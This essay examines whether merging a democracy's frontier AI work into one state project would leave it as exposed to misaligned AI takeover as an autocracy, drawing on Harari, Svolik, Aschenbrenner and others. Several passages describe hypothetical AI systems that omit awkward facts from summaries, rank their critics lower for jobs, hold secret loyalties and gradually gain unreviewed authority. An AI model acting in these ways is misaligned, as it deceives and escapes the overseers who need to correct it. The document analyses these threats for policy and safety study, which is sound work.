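# Centralized AI projects in democracies and the risk of misaligned AI takeover

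## What is a centralized AI project, and what is exposure to AI takeover?

A centralized AI project is a single state-directed programme that does all or nearly all of a country's frontier AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, summarize a legal file and work through a physics problem. In the United States, competing private companies build these models. Some people want democracies to merge or nationalize that work to beat a rival, following the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, places such a merger at the extreme end of a range of ways a government could control AI.

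The goal is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI would consist of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a government that built AGI would have a strong reason to restrict access to them.

Power in a democracy is divided among many separate bodies, which some people expect to help it resist a misaligned AI system. A centralized AI project would remove part of that division, so one worry is that it would make the democracy less able to resist such a system.

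### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

Developers train a frontier model by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well, and they cannot fully predict what it will have learned. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two ways this can happen. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what people want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. Neither case involves malice, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could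 AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe would not require it.

AI takeover means that a misaligned AI gains lasting control over a state or the world against people's will. The more common term in the AI safety literature is "loss of control", which is broader. Bengio and colleagues use it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, even if those systems don't rule anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. An AI-enabled coup is a separate danger, in which a small group of people seizes power for themselves, using AI in place of human supporters.

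A misaligned system could gain power without hacking anything. Suppose a prime minister's office runs its paperwork through an AI system. Training rewarded the system whenever officials accepted its drafts, so it learned to get drafts accepted. It leaves awkward facts out of its summaries because officials then raise fewer objections. It also prepares shortlists of job candidates, and it ranks those who have questioned its work slightly lower. After two years, most of the people around the prime minister trust the system, and the prime minister signs a memo in which it proposes issuing routine orders without review. Nobody has broken a rule, and this is still well short of a takeover because officials could still reverse the decision. However, most of their information about the system now comes from the system itself.

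*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, contains a similar invented story in which a classified American council oversees all the country's AI work. AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what reaches its members. The systems have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and they steer the council towards the interests of the company that built them. AI systems pursuing a goal that nobody chose could steer the council in the same way.

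There is little real evidence for the mechanism, though people do rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. That setting is very different from a cabinet office, where the stakes are higher and more people are looking. Reliance can also constrain people who see the problem clearly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

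Experts disagree about how likely AI takeover is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that then-current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. Systems have become considerably more capable since. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more philosophical doubt about the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power. That argument rests on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Thorstad argues that the argument needs a strong version of this idea and that its leading defenders have not established one.

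### What "centralization" can mean

People use "centralized" for at least five different changes, and a country can make any one of them without the others. For example, one country could have a national AI institute that works openly, while another could leave its AI companies in private hands and direct them through secret orders.

| What can be centralized | Open state institute | Private firms under secret orders |
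| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | One | Three |
| Ownership | The state | Private shareholders |
| Command (who decides what to build and when to stop) | A ministry, under a published charter | A security agency, through binding orders |
| Secrecy | The institute publishes its test results and its accidents | Staff may not discuss the work, or the orders |
| Access (who may use the models) | Any resident or business, for a fee | The strongest models go only to the military and the intelligence agencies |

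By definition, only the open institute is a centralized project. The three firms are under soft nationalization, in which the state controls private AI companies through contracts, licences, orders or shareholdings without taking ownership of them. Yet a journalist or an opposition politician could find out far more about the institute than about the firms. The firms might in principle catch one another's mistakes, but the orders forbid them to share what they find. The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent checks, meaning people or bodies that can find or stop a problem and do not answer to those who run the AI project.

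American law may already allow the government to centralize command of AI development without changing who owns the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government that used the Act to claim the computing power needed for training could in effect ban frontier development outside its own project. Whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

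A state can also be deeply involved in AI development without reducing it to a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that concludes with great uncertainty that centralization is probably harmful, mentions defence contracting and public–private partnerships as ways to do this. More than one state can also share control of a project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* treats the choice between a government-led and a private project as separate from the choice between one government and a coalition.

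### Pluralistic and autocratic societies

In a pluralistic society, courts, legislatures, companies, the press and other bodies hold power independently of the government. In an autocracy, the ruler can overrule or replace nearly all of them. Real countries lie somewhere between these extremes.

Elections are only a rough guide to how pluralistic a country is. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But a country can vote freely and have a timid press, or rig its elections and leave its large companies mostly alone. A country can also be pluralistic in most of its affairs and closed in one. A centralized AI project could close off AI in this way, shutting out courts and newspapers while elections went on as before. If autocracies are easier for a misaligned AI to take over,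 the features that make them easier might also appear inside a democracy's AI programme.

### Exposure in four steps

Exposure is the chance that a society suffers an AI takeover. Four things have to go wrong:

1. Building: someone builds a misaligned AI capable of takeover.
2. Authority: people give it authority, or it gains authority by other means.
3. Detection: nobody notices in time.
4. Stopping: those who notice cannot stop it.

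Exposure is then a product of four conditional probabilities, where the bar "|" means "given that":

exposure = P(built) × P(authority | built) × P(unnoticed | built, authority) × P(unstopped | built, authority, unnoticed)

The last two terms need careful definition, because nobody could stop a takeover that nobody ever noticed. "In time" means early enough for ordinary measures, such as withdrawing the system's permissions, to be enough. The stopping step covers what people do if they find out later than that, including winning back control, because a takeover has to last. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act while a response can still work, so an engineer's memo that sits unread in a classified inbox does not count as detection.

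This kind of calculation follows Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. This gave about 5% by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask what could save humanity. They describe four layers of protection and assess each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Their last layer is the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. The four steps above treat detecting and disabling separately, since a society might be good at one and bad at the other.

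Multiplying in this way does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. This works only if people estimate the conditional probabilities honestly, which is easy to get wrong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much dependence between failures can matter. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single flaw defeats them all. In a ministry where a single AI model drafts the orders, screens the staff and reads the audit logs, the auditors may have an excellent record, but it is little evidence of how they would perform if the model helping them were itself misaligned.

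Carlsmith lists other problems with the method. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Adding steps tends to lower the answer, whatever the truth. The disaster can also happen by a route that the steps leave out, so the product is a lower bound. At least one such route is important here. A government might receive a clear warning in time and carry on anyway for fear of losing a race.

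Each kind of centralization affects different steps. Reducing the number of projects first affects building. Competing developers face race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety work to finish first, and a merger would relieve some of it. But Forethought notes that rivals also compete to look responsible, and finds it unclear whether one American project would calm or inflame a race with China. Having fewer projects also affects detection, because rival developers are among the few outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. It could affect stopping as well. A lone project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and if its AI then went wrong, nobody else would have anything comparable to use against it.

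State command probably has the most effect on authority. Forethought expects a single project to grow closer to the government than any one of several would, because a government has limited attention and only one head. A system that already works inside the state would also need less additional authority to take over. State command also determines who may order a shutdown. Secrecy makes detection harder by hiding faults from outsiders, but it also protects the weights from thieves who might run the model without safeguards. Wide access gives a misaligned model more places in which to gain authority, but it also gives more people the chance to discover its faults and capable AI of their own with which to respond. Ownership may matter least by itself. A private owner can sometimes refuse an order or go to court, but a firm under binding secret orders has little freedom to do either.

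An example with invented numbers shows why the steps have to stay separate. If the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, exposure is 2%. Suppose a merger halves the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system, from 0.2 to 0.1. Exposure falls to 1%. But if the merger's secrecy also doubles the chance that nobody notices in time, from 0.4 to 0.8, exposure returns to 2%. Readers who find Thorstad persuasive will use a far smaller first probability, which makes exposure small in every society. They can still compare two societies that are equally likely to build such a system, because the first probability cancels out of the ratio of their exposures.

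If a democracy centralized its frontier AI development in one project, would it be as exposed to AI takeover as an autocracy? Could anyone design such a project so that independent checks on it survive?

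## Why might an autocracy be easier for a misaligned AI to take over?

The best-known argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose 2024 book *Nexus* treats political systems as information networks. In a dictatorship, information flows to a single hub and orders flow out of it, whereas in a democracy, companies, associations and private citizens make many decisions without asking the central government. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with *Noema*, Harari argued that an AI would find a dictatorship easier to capture because whoever controls the person at the top controls the empire.

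In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari said that even an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In an authoritarian system, it would have to manipulate only one paranoid individual. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Harari's book, notes that he means this as a warning to dictators, not a prediction.

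Harari had described a different route in a June 2020 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, which Barmé published in *Viral Alarm* (2020). Suppose China's Communist Party lets an algorithm appoint its lower-ranking officials. The algorithm collects data on the party's 80 million members and learns from experience. Soon nobody can explain why it promotes one person over another, but the leaders trust it. By the time members of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, become alarmed, the algorithm has chosen everyone below them. In this story, the Politburo loses control by delegating too much, without anyone tricking it.

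Harari also thinks that AI could make dictatorships stronger. Soviet planners could not process all the information that reached Moscow, and AI might let their successors do so. This is compatible with dictatorships being easier for an AI to take over, because a ruler who used AI to run everything from one office would have more power over the population, and an AI that took control of that office would gain all of that power.

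The argument combines four claims about autocracies: an AI has fewer people to win over, subordinates are afraid to report bad news, nobody can easily replace the leader, and few experts work outside the state's reach. Someone could accept one of these and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

### How many people an AI would have to win over

The number of people or bodies that could block an AI could greatly affect its chance of taking over. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 50% chance of winning over each one. It would succeed half the time against a single ruler, but less than 2% of the time if it had to win over six bodies that decided independently. The gap is much smaller if the same trick works on all six, or if the AI can ignore most of them. For example, an AI that controlled what an American president knew about a military crisis might not need the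 agreement of a campaign group, or even of a governor.

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* counts the authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases where the cause was clear, insiders removed 205 leaders, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed only 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. This fits Harari's claim that autocrats have most to fear from their own subordinates.

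Harari's idea that an AI has only one person to win over is less convincing if generals and ministers can remove the ruler. They then hold some of the power themselves, and they might act if the ruler seemed to have become a puppet. Svolik distinguishes "contested" autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from "established" ones, who have escaped that threat. Harari's idea suits an established autocrat, such as Stalin after the purges of the 1930s, much better than it suits an unstable junta. Countries can also move between the two conditions. Timoneda and colleagues, who studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, found that leaders sometimes get a chance to take power from their allies quickly. Plots by insiders create such chances, but failed assassinations by outsiders and the outbreak of civil war do not.

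Even where allies could act, acting is dangerous. Svolik points out that dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce agreements among the powerful, so disputes can always end in violence. A minister who suspects that an AI is steering the ruler must either keep quiet or join a coup that may fail, whereas an American senator with the same suspicion can call a hearing without risking their safety.

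The count has limits as evidence about AI. It leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left by a constitutional procedure, so the finding that insiders removed two-thirds does not apply to all dictators. It also covers only removals, but a misaligned AI might prefer to keep the ruler in place and control what the ruler hears. Harari supports that possibility with stories about Roman emperors and Chinese courts, and nobody seems to have counted how often rulers were controlled this way.

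### Whether bad news reaches the ruler

In an autocracy, an engineer in a security ministry might notice that the AI system used to vet officials gives low marks to anyone who has criticized it. Reporting the fault would mean accusing the minister, who recommended the system to the ruler, and no newspaper would print the story.

The ruler may also have chosen officials who would not notice a flaw in an AI system. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models the choice of officials as a game between a dictator and a senior official. A competent official is better at telling a serious plotter from a hopeless one, and so better at judging when betrayal would be worthwhile. Weak rulers therefore prefer mediocre officials who will stay loyal. If this is right, the rulers most afraid of being overthrown have the advisers least able to find such a flaw.

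Distorted information is a problem for the AI system too. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace rejected Harari's earlier suggestion that AI would give dictatorships a decisive advantage. Farrell argued again in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) that officials manipulate any figures that affect their careers, and that machine learning is very unlikely to fix a problem whose cause is political. Yang makes a similar point about ordinary citizens in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*: people under repression hide what they think, so the more repression there is, the less an AI can learn from data about them. Yang and Roberts write in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can fill some of the gap.

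This makes an autocrat's AI more likely to make serious mistakes, but also less likely to be good at palace politics, because a system that has learned about the court from flattering reports may misjudge whom it needs to win over. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

A ruler could use AI to watch officials directly instead of relying on their reports. But Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that the less evidence a system needs to flag someone, the fewer real threats it misses and the more innocent people it accuses. Better engineering cannot remove this tradeoff. A misaligned system could exploit it by flagging an engineer who had been asking awkward questions. The ruler would know that some flags were wrong, but would have no independent way to tell whether this was one of them.

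The research gives fairly good reason to expect that in an autocracy, news of problems takes longer to reach someone who can act on it, but it does not measure whether engineers there report faults in AI systems. An autocrat might welcome news of a software fault much more than news of an unpopular policy. Elites in some autocracies also have working channels for sharing information. Svolik argues that politburos and ruling councils that meet regularly under fixed rules make it easier for allies to see what the ruler is doing.

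### Replacing a captured leader

Elections let a country remove a leader who has come under an AI's influence without anyone having to prove it, because voters only have to dislike the results. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a form of control because politicians who pursue goals that voters don't share can expect to lose office. Harari adds that elections are not enough, since a leader who controls the courts and the media can keep holding and winning them.

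Established autocrats can stay in power for decades. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century. Svolik notes that Saddam Hussein ruled until a foreign army removed him, Muammar Gaddafi until an uprising did, and Stalin until he died of a stroke. An AI that had won such a ruler's trust could have decades to use it.

Replacing a leader solves the problem only if it also ends the AI's influence. A president who inherits the same system for briefings and appointments will get the same slanted summaries and a staff that the system helped to choose. In *AI futures*, Martin (2026) discusses Harari's book and his wider point about "self-correcting mechanisms", explaining that Harari values institutions that can change their own rules, such as a constitution with an amendment procedure. Such institutions could let a democracy ban the system as well as replace the president, though people would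 first have to work out that the system was to blame.

### Expertise outside the state

Companies, universities and newspapers can hinder a takeover only if someone in them can recognize what an AI is doing. In a democracy, an expert who finds a fault can usually publish it even if the government objects. An autocracy may have equally good experts, but the state can silence them or pressure their employers. This difference is plausible, but Harari offers much less evidence for it than for the danger from subordinates.

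The outsiders may also have AI of their own. In the 2020 conversation, Tang suggested that people use several AI assistants and let them compare their advice, so that if one kept giving advice against its user's interests, the others could warn the user. Econlib (2023) argued similarly that the risk to whole societies from AI is much lower if individuals, companies and decentralized governments can all share the technology.

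That protection is weaker if everyone uses the same few models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's model could affect many organizations at once. If a governor's office, a newspaper and a congressional committee all asked the same model whether the president's new policy was sensible, their opinions would not be independent. In the invented example above, the AI's chance of winning over all six bodies could rise from under 2% to nearly 50%.

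### Objections to the argument

**Democratic checks are slow.** Courts can take years to decide a case, and Tang complained that a vote conveys about three bits of information every four years. Harari worries that AI is developing too quickly for democracies to correct their mistakes. One reply is that autocracies rely on people too, and their officials notice problems no faster. But an autocrat who did notice a problem could order a system switched off the same day, while an elected government might debate it for months.

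The strength of this argument depends on how a takeover would happen. Harari has in mind a gradual one, in which people hand over decisions piece by piece, so slow checks such as courts may still act in time. He considers it extremely unlikely that a single computer will decide to kill everyone and take over the world. If an AI did take over in a few days through cyberattacks or weapons, courts would make little difference, so the argument carries less weight for readers who think a sudden takeover is likely.

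**An open society gives an AI more ways to gain influence.** In *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, host Aza Raskin started his conversation with Tang from the view that open societies are more vulnerable than closed ones to generative AI. Anyone can join a public debate in an open society, including a bot. Harari's example is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, when Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful videos because they kept people watching. These videos contributed to the violence against the Rohingya minority. Facebook's internal research estimated that its algorithm had automatically played 53% of all videos watched in the country.

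An AI that can influence public debate is still far from controlling a state. Closed societies are also vulnerable to AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that every state is increasingly vulnerable to hacking and to AI agents working remotely. More worryingly, an AI could take over a democracy in two stages. Harari fears that bots could make public debate so chaotic that people accept authoritarian rule to restore order. The AI would then have only a single ruler to overcome, without having had to defeat Congress and the courts one by one.

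**An autocrat who fears subordinates may also fear AI.** Egorov and Sonin's model suggests this, since a ruler who avoids hiring a brilliant minister has similar reasons to avoid a very capable AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* adds that an autocrat cannot threaten an AI into confessing or obeying. Harari hopes dictators will see the danger and advises them not to rush into using AI.

However, the same fear could push autocrats towards AI. A ruler who distrusts every general may like an adviser that has no relatives, no troops and no obvious ambition. A cautious ruler could set up an independent body to supervise the AI, but Harari notes that such a body would also limit the ruler's own power. There is no good evidence yet on whether most autocrats will give AI any authority, and they may well differ. If many refuse, much of the difference in vulnerability between autocracies and democracies disappears.

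As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from companies in a democracy, the United States, so a misaligned AI capable of takeover may well appear there first. It might also be able to take over without getting past Congress or the courts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the systems that AI companies use internally, warns that governments could come to depend on these systems for strategic work. Companies might even use them to advise governments, which could gradually shift a society's decisions away from its democratic institutions.

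This is a good objection to the claim that democracies are safer overall. Harari compares how two societies would cope with the same AI, and gives no reason to think that both are equally likely to build one. An American lead also gives little protection to autocracies that can buy, copy or steal the models. A takeover in one country could endanger the rest, which is why Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

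### What the argument assumes about AI development

In his comparison, Harari assumes that a democracy's AI is spread out in roughly the same way as its political power. The president does not command the companies that build the models. Legislators, judges and journalists can get technical advice from people who don't work for the president and use AI systems that the president's office doesn't run. A centralized project would undo much of this, even if the country kept its elections, courts and free press.

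Democracies already run some AI systems in a closed way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. Centralized systems under executive command, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many people shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them to account. The study was about how AI helps governments become authoritarian, so it is only indirect evidence about misaligned AI.

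## Who wants a single national AI project, and is one inevitable?

Americans who call for a national AI project mostly want either to beat China or to take a powerful industry out of private hands. Only some of their proposals would merge the AI companies.

### Proposals to beat China

The best-known proposal is in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected companies to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, soon after AGI. He predicted that the leading American companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge into a national effort with the government in charge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and allied democracies would join. The researchers might not become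 government employees. Aschenbrenner compared the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture among the government, AI companies and big cloud-computing companies.

The idea gained official support that November. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. They wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

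The commission did not ask the companies to merge or say who should run the programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios, in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Its recommendation could therefore leave several companies competing, each with a large government contract. When Axios asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His reply gives a reason to care who builds AGI first, but does not address the danger of a system that neither government can control.

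*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the practical problems of a national project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and AI researchers. They left open whether the government should own the AI companies, but thought a project would realistically have to be a public–private partnership. If one department oversaw it, that would probably be the Department of Energy, which has expertise in supercomputers, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the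 AI and the chain of command. They also want the United States to delay China's progress.

### Proposals to change who owns AI

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government turn the two companies into public agencies if investors decide they will never make enough money. Laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional owners would run the data centres under rules like those for water and electricity. The agencies would work openly and try to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI. Other AI companies could stay private, so the result would not be a single project.

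The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should seize the AI companies from the "oligarchs" who control them and pay the owners nothing. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) also argues for going beyond Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half the shares of the major AI companies.

Ackerman had described a legal route a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an article in his newsletter, Forever Wars. When the companies ran short of money, the government would use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts on terms close to confiscation. He accepted that the Act might not allow outright nationalization. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property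 lapse.

The proposals aimed at China would mainly change who commands AI development and how secret it is. A misaligned AI would probably face more independent checks in Schneier and Sanders's open laboratories than at a guarded site staffed by a few hundred people with security clearances. Ackerman's plan could end up resembling either. He wants ordinary people to gain power over AI, but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, and he imagines the military having operational control of the data centres.

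### Theft of model weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. In Situational Awareness, he argues that a private company probably could not withstand all-out Chinese espionage, and that protecting the model weights would require help from intelligence agencies, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres.

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The public evidence they cite is more limited, and includes a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and a hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. For the rest they rely largely on anonymous insiders, one of whom reported a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They also point out that American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies, so China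 may know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does.

Even if Harris and Harris are right about the spying, a merger would not fix many of the weaknesses they found, because they are in the equipment. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, the small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is off. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that a saboteur could use. A merged project would have to buy from the same suppliers at first, and moving production to the United States would take years. Forethought notes that the government could provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. It adds that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks.

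There is a better security argument for taking the strongest models off the market. Harris and Harris think superintelligence would need the highest level of protection defined in a widely cited 2024 report on securing model weights. That level includes storing the weights on a completely isolated network, which a company would find very hard to combine with selling access to millions of customers. But the government could impose the same isolation on three companies separately, so the threat of theft is a good reason for the state to get involved in security and a much weaker reason to merge them.

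### Pooling computing power

Developers generally get more capable models by training them with more computing power. American companies divide the country's AI chips between them, so a merged project could train a larger model than any one company could.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a national AI project could become. Berg and Ho work with Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. They assumed that the government would pool private computing resources and that total spending would reach the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at about 0.8%, or $244 billion.

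Using the Apollo figure for three years, they calculated the size of a 100-day training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

- 0.8 is the share of the money that goes on hardware.
- The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.
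- 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the number of operations per second that a dollar bought in 2025.
- 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days.
- 0.4 allows for chips reaching only 40% of their maximum speed in practice.
- 2 allows for less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.

Berg and Ho checked this by projecting the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. In their projection, American buyers would have the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline estimate of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by the end of 2027 is between the two results. That run would be about 500 times the size of the largest when they wrote and arrive about two years ahead of the existing trend.

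The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could secure this much power, since developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They were less sure there would be enough time, because engineers have to run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and money does not speed those up much. The estimate also leaves out the possibility of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips just when a government most wanted a project.

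An Apollo-sized budget is no longer large by the industry's standards. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the biggest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion of combined capital spending that year. Some of that money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and the companies use most of their AI chips to serve customers or run experiments. Even so, a national project would mostly redirect money that companies already spend.

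Berg and Ho give a more useful number for judging a merger in one of their notes. Pooling alone, with no extra money or electricity, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Companies had been increasing the computing power of their largest training runs about fourfold a year, so pooling would equal roughly one year of that growth. That gain could matter in a close race, but it would be easy to lose, because merging several large companies, moving their staff and getting everyone a security clearance could take a year.

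### Rising training costs

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) argues that investment and computing power could keep growing exponentially until 2030. Chessen and Martell write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Few companies can afford that, and each further increase could force another company out.

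High costs could also lead to state ownership if the companies fail. Schneier and Sanders point out that a new model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, and that competitors give away models only a few months behind the best. An AI company might then be unable to recover what it spent on training. If it faced bankruptcy, the government might buy it to keep its researchers and models in American hands.

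But the same costs make it harder for the government to take over a healthy industry. Harris and Harris calculate that the $300 billion cloud companies expected to spend in 2025 was almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. They doubt that Congress would pay for the whole project without a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, and by then it might be too late to build a secure one. The best solution they heard was to let private investors keep paying and give them the profits from any models that the project could safely sell. The project would then still depend on investors and customers.

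### Fear of a rival's lead

Many supporters of a national project fear that China could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They expect AI to take over AI research, so that each generation of systems quickly builds a better one. If this made research ten times faster, a country that automated it six months before its rival could use those months to make progress that would previously have taken five years. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of only months could decide a war.

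Harris and Harris argue that a lead is also valuable to people who worry more about misaligned AI than about China, because a country that is far ahead has time to stop and work on controlling its systems. But they add that if the country gets very close to superintelligence before it has the means to control it, pushing forward could create more problems than it solves. A lead then helps only if the leading country is willing to slow down, and a project that Congress had set up to win a race might find slowing down politically difficult.

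A project might not produce much of a lead. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not hide such a large power supply, so China would know about the project from the start. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to sabotage the American effort. But they also argue that a project would change little because China is already racing and spying as hard as it can. These claims are hard to reconcile, since if China cannot go faster, there is no reason to expect a project to make it speed up.

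### Military value

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first, and that democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments. He says a private chief executive who commanded it might be able to overthrow the state. He adds that Americans limit the government's power over nuclear weapons through courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, not by giving companies their own arsenals.

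This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence under one executive's sole command, but it is less clear that a centralized project would solve the problem. Harris and Harris warn that the political appointee overseeing a project, in a four-year job, might end up with more power than any leader in history. They think existing checks and balances, which Aschenbrenner trusts, would fail when faced with superintelligence.

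Governments also dislike suppliers who can refuse them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The article presents the dispute as one over who decides which uses are safe and lawful, and argues that such disputes make nationalization plausible. They could equally well lead a government to write stricter contracts or issue orders. A military that wants reliable access to AI also has a reason to keep several suppliers, so that it can turn to another if one refuses or fails.

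### Is a merger inevitable?

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that a national AI project is inevitable, whether or not it is a good idea. He draws a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In late February 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. He expects a similar change of mood once officials see what AI can do, and he expects some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

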